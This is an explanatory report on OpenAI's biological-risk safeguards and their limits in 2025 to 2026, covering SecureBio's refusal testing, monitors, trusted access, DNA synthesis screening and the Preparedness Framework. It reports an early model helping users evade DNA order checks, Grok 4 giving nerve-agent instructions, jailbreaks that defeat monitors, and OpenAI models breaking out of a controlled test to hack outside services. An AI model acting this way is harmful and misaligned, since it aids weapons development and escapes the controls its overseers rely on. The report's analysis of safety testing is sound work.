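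OpenAI disclosed very little about how it applied the standard. The system card's short security section lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, and monitoring, along with teams that look for intruders and untrustworthy insiders. Much of the wording comes from the June post. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold details, since they could help a thief. Its own framework addresses this by requiring regular independent audits and public summaries of the findings. The security section mentions no audit, so Stein-Perlman's objection seems largely justified for ChatGPT agent.

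OpenAI gave a few more details a year later in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that it had encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. It did this because of Astra's cybersecurity abilities, but the same measures make it harder to steal a model with High biological capability.

### A gap in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November 2026 that the company still relies on several layers of protection. The company has strengthened some of them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even without the monitors that protect the public version. It had also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems flag as potentially high-risk. This partly addresses the problem of persistent attackers, because suspicious behaviour can now make the model itself more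 cautious.

But the next version showed that a layer can fail unexpectedly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes tests of the model with different combinations of safeguards. One test measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the monitors off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

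In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio acknowledged that this can reduce the direct risk, but warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. A version of the model without any biological safeguards was also fairly good at the task, scoring 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

SecureBio told OpenAI about its early findings on 30 October, 18 days before the public release. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test even with the monitors off. In the versions with full production safeguards, the monitors had blocked every request throughout.

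The monitors would therefore probably have protected the public product from these particular requests even without the correction, but the product would have depended on them almost entirely. As SecureBio pointed out, an attacker might get past the monitors with a jailbreak, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals would be an important remaining defence.

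A model can refuse every request in a test without establishing the reliability that Heidecke wanted. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need to see about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. SecureBio's main test of refusals in biology, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, and some of those are harmless questions that a model should answer. Even correct responses to all 542 would leave open a failure rate of about one in 180.

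Results can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly on models from ten developers. Most scores stayed about the same between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

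## The biodefense summit and the response of experts and critics

Safeguards on OpenAI's models can't stop an attacker who uses another company's. OpenAI acknowledged this in its June 2025 post, noting that not every organisation would take the same precautions. It therefore promised some work beyond its own products, starting with a biodefense summit the following month. It also offered vetted institutions fuller access to its models and supported stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. There is little public record of the summit, while the other two promises led to programmes and proposals about a year later. Critics mostly accepted that the danger was real, but objected that OpenAI was helping to create it or that the public had to trust the company to control it.

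### What became of the summit

OpenAI planned to bring together "a select group of government researchers and NGOs" in July 2025. It wanted them to discuss dual-use risks and explore how its models could speed up research, including work on new treatments. It also hoped to deepen its partnerships with the US and allied governments.

The best evidence that the summit took place is an undated article by Teran, the NTI consultant who praised the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. Teran wrote in the past tense that the summit had brought these groups together to explore biodefense uses of OpenAI's models, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. This suggests defensive uses got most of the attention, but the account is a single sentence that closely follows OpenAI's announcement, so it is weak evidence of what participants discussed.

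OpenAI does not appear to have published the summit's exact date, a list of participants or any findings. It may have had good reasons to keep discussion of weaknesses in biodefense private, but a short summary of what participants agreed would probably have been safe. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, reviews the company's earlier biosecurity work and mentions Los Alamos and the UK AI Security Institute, but not the summit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the summit influenced anything that came later.

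### Better models for defenders

The summit was based on the idea that a model able to troubleshoot an attacker's experiment can also help a scientist develop a vaccine. Restricting everyone equally would also deny scientists that help, but giving defenders a fuller version and the public a restricted one might help defence more than attack. OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration".

Defence can be slow. A new vaccine needs clinical trials and factories, so a model that speeds up the design shortens only part of the process. OpenAI accepts that progress in biology depends on such physical work, which is one reason to equip defenders before a crisis begins.

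In April 2026, ten months after its warning, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for research in biology and drug discovery. On 29 May, a date reported by the Miami Herald, it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers of defensive tools free use of the model. It also opened the model to selected US and allied government teams working on public health and biodefense. The first partners included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders; Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory; and CEPI, an international coalition that tries to speed up vaccine development.

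At the launch, the partners had plans but few results. Fourth Eon looked forward to testing the model, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build it into a protein-design system. A week later, on 4 June, OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), promising to measure whether AI improves defence in practice. The plan also covers early warning of outbreaks, diagnostics, and protective measures such as cleaner indoor air.

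Trusted access replaces some technical safeguards with a judgment about people. OpenAI looks for institutions with a suitable mission, expertise and governance. It limits access to authorised users, monitors them where appropriate, and can withdraw access. But a trustworthy institution can have an untrustworthy employee. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, attributes the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 to a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. That laboratory would presumably have passed any institutional vetting, so checks on individual users matter a great deal.

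OpenAI also bars partners from using its models for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. It defines this research using a US executive order or whatever federal framework replaces it. The US government, whose agencies are among the intended users, could therefore change what the exclusion covers.

### Checks on DNA orders

Synthesis screening means companies making custom DNA and RNA check each order for dangerous sequences and make sure the customer is legitimate. It's a useful second barrier because it works whichever AI model an attacker used, even if that model's safeguards failed. It does nothing about threats that don't require custom DNA or RNA, such as chemical weapons.

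In its June 2025 post, OpenAI called for stronger screening that would build on a recent executive order. That order, from May 2025, gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 federal screening framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the office that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). His letter suggests that the policy OpenAI had hoped to build on had stalled.

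On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

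The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also covers the machines that make DNA. The signatories want manufacturers to keep records of orders so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the initial screening. These records would help them trace an attacker who splits a dangerous sequence into orders that each look harmless.

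The signatories' claim about AI was more modest than those in many headlines. They called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that AI would meaningfully lower the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. They also argued that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. This may be why they won support from both Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and people who build the models.

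Signing placed little burden on OpenAI, since the new rules would apply to DNA manufacturers. But the leaders of some of those manufacturers, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too. Many of the largest manufacturers already screen orders voluntarily, so a law would mainly affect competitors that don't.

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a screening bill in February 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in June that it was moving slowly through Congress. One signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a law without audits or penalties would be voluntary in practice. The writer also thought separate state laws, like one proposed in California, would be easy to get around.

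### Responses to the June warning

Few biosecurity specialists seem to have commented publicly on the warning when it came out. Axios quoted only OpenAI executives. Nolan's article in Fortune relied on the Axios interview and the blog post, and it quoted no outside experts either. Ho and Berg had published their review of biological risk tests five days earlier, so it was not a response to OpenAI.

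The technology news site Futurism, which misread the threshold, accused OpenAI of "bragging" about how advanced its models would be. AI companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful. But OpenAI had also said that its existing models were below the High threshold, and a month later it admitted that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The High rating also committed OpenAI to blocking answers that some paying customers wanted. These facts make it less likely that OpenAI was simply boasting, although its motives may have been mixed, and its forecast could be correct even if it was self-interested.

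Futurism also complained that OpenAI was pressing ahead with these models instead of heading off the danger, which is a harder objection to answer. OpenAI's reply is that the same abilities could produce new drugs and vaccines. Another reply is that OpenAI would gain little time by stopping alone, because other developers catch up quickly. Adler (2025) had made the point about other developers in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, three weeks before the warning. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed its first, o1.

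However, fast copying by rivals is also a reason for the leading company to slow down. If rivals copy each advance within months, OpenAI's progress helps less careful developers reach the same level sooner. How much this matters depends on whether those developers would have got there almost as soon on their own, which is very hard to know.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios on the day of the announcement that the models' growing power showed the importance of a global AI build-out that was "really U.S.-led". He also wanted to expand OpenAI's work with the US national laboratories. In the announcement, OpenAI presented safety and security as businesses that would "pencil out for investors" and promised to help such start-ups grow. A reader could reasonably suspect that OpenAI was using the danger to argue for policies and investments that would benefit it.

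The appeal to investors is easier to defend than Lehane's argument about US leadership. Better outbreak detection and DNA screening need money, and they can protect people even if investors profit. US leadership reduces biological risk only if American companies protect their models better than others do. A month later, the newsletter Transformer reported a counterexample in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. xAI, an American company, had released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers found that it would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents.

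### Responses to the July launch

In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its test results, which gave commentators more to judge. Teran called OpenAI's approach industry-leading and especially approved of its decision to act before it had proof of danger. Teran also welcomed the detailed system card and the use of outside testers, and wanted other developers to do the same.

This was praise for OpenAI's openness and caution more than a finding that its safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman, who read the same system card, doubted that they would hold against a persistent attacker. Teran also left open whether they would, and asked how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access without shutting out legitimate ones or weakening security. The 2026 action plan answers this only partly, because OpenAI lists the qualities it wants in an institution but doesn't explain how it checks for them.

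Transformer was more worried about who was making the decisions. On 18 July 2025, it credited OpenAI with taking precautions but warned that the public was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) repeated the point four days later. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He was defending the launch, but his remark also illustrates the problem, since another company could release its model without them. Barak and others accused xAI of doing something close to this with Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, although it had not published the results.

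Outsiders were already improving the safeguards, which is the best answer to Transformer's criticism. OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found before the launch, and Transformer knew of no earlier case of a government body directly making a model safer. But the institute could do this only because OpenAI gave it early access. OpenAI has since written a separate framework to satisfy Californian and European law, so its goodwill is no longer the only constraint. The decision to release a model still depends heavily on the company's own rules and how it applies them.

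### How firmly do OpenAI's rules bind it?

The "marginal risk" clause in the Preparedness Framework is one reason for doubt. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

There is some logic to this, because if attackers can already use an unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm while still getting in the way of legitimate scientists. But requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's offers little protection when the rival has almost none. If several companies followed the same rule, each could lower its standards towards the worst developer's. The clause also forbids any change that would meaningfully raise overall risk, but OpenAI itself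 decides whether a change would do so.

OpenAI had an early opportunity to use the clause when xAI released Grok 4 the week before ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI still applied its High safeguards to the agent. It might not have been able to invoke the clause anyway, because xAI had published nothing that would confirm Grok 4's biological capability. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause since.

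The framework has also led OpenAI to warn early of other dangers. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) compared this to the June warning about biology, which the release of ChatGPT agent had borne out. As in June, OpenAI combined the forecast with a list of safeguards and a promise of special access for defenders.

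In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, which raised the question of whether it would follow its own rule and halt development. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August 2026, after Astra had apparently reached that level, it was still describing the update as future work.

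OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

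But some training of Astra continued under tighter security, so this was less than the full halt a reader of the framework might have expected. OpenAI could argue that it had specified safeguards for the work it allowed. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after first suspecting a Critical capability, and it decided for itself what its own rule required. The rules clearly affected what OpenAI did but left it a great deal of freedom. A model with Critical biological capability would fall under the same rule.

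OpenAI also reorganised the people who apply the framework, though accounts of the change differ. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. On 18 August, OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, separate people are responsible for biology and cybersecurity, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a single team still exists.

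The new arrangement could work better, because people who assess biological risk may have more influence over a model when they work alongside the engineers building it. But they may also find it harder to object to a release their colleagues want. TNW worried that no single team would be responsible for declaring a model Critical, though the April 2025 framework gave that judgment to the Safety Advisory Group, not to the Preparedness team.

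Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Heidecke, who had called for "near perfection" in June 2025, had left the company by mid-August 2026. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on self-improving AI.
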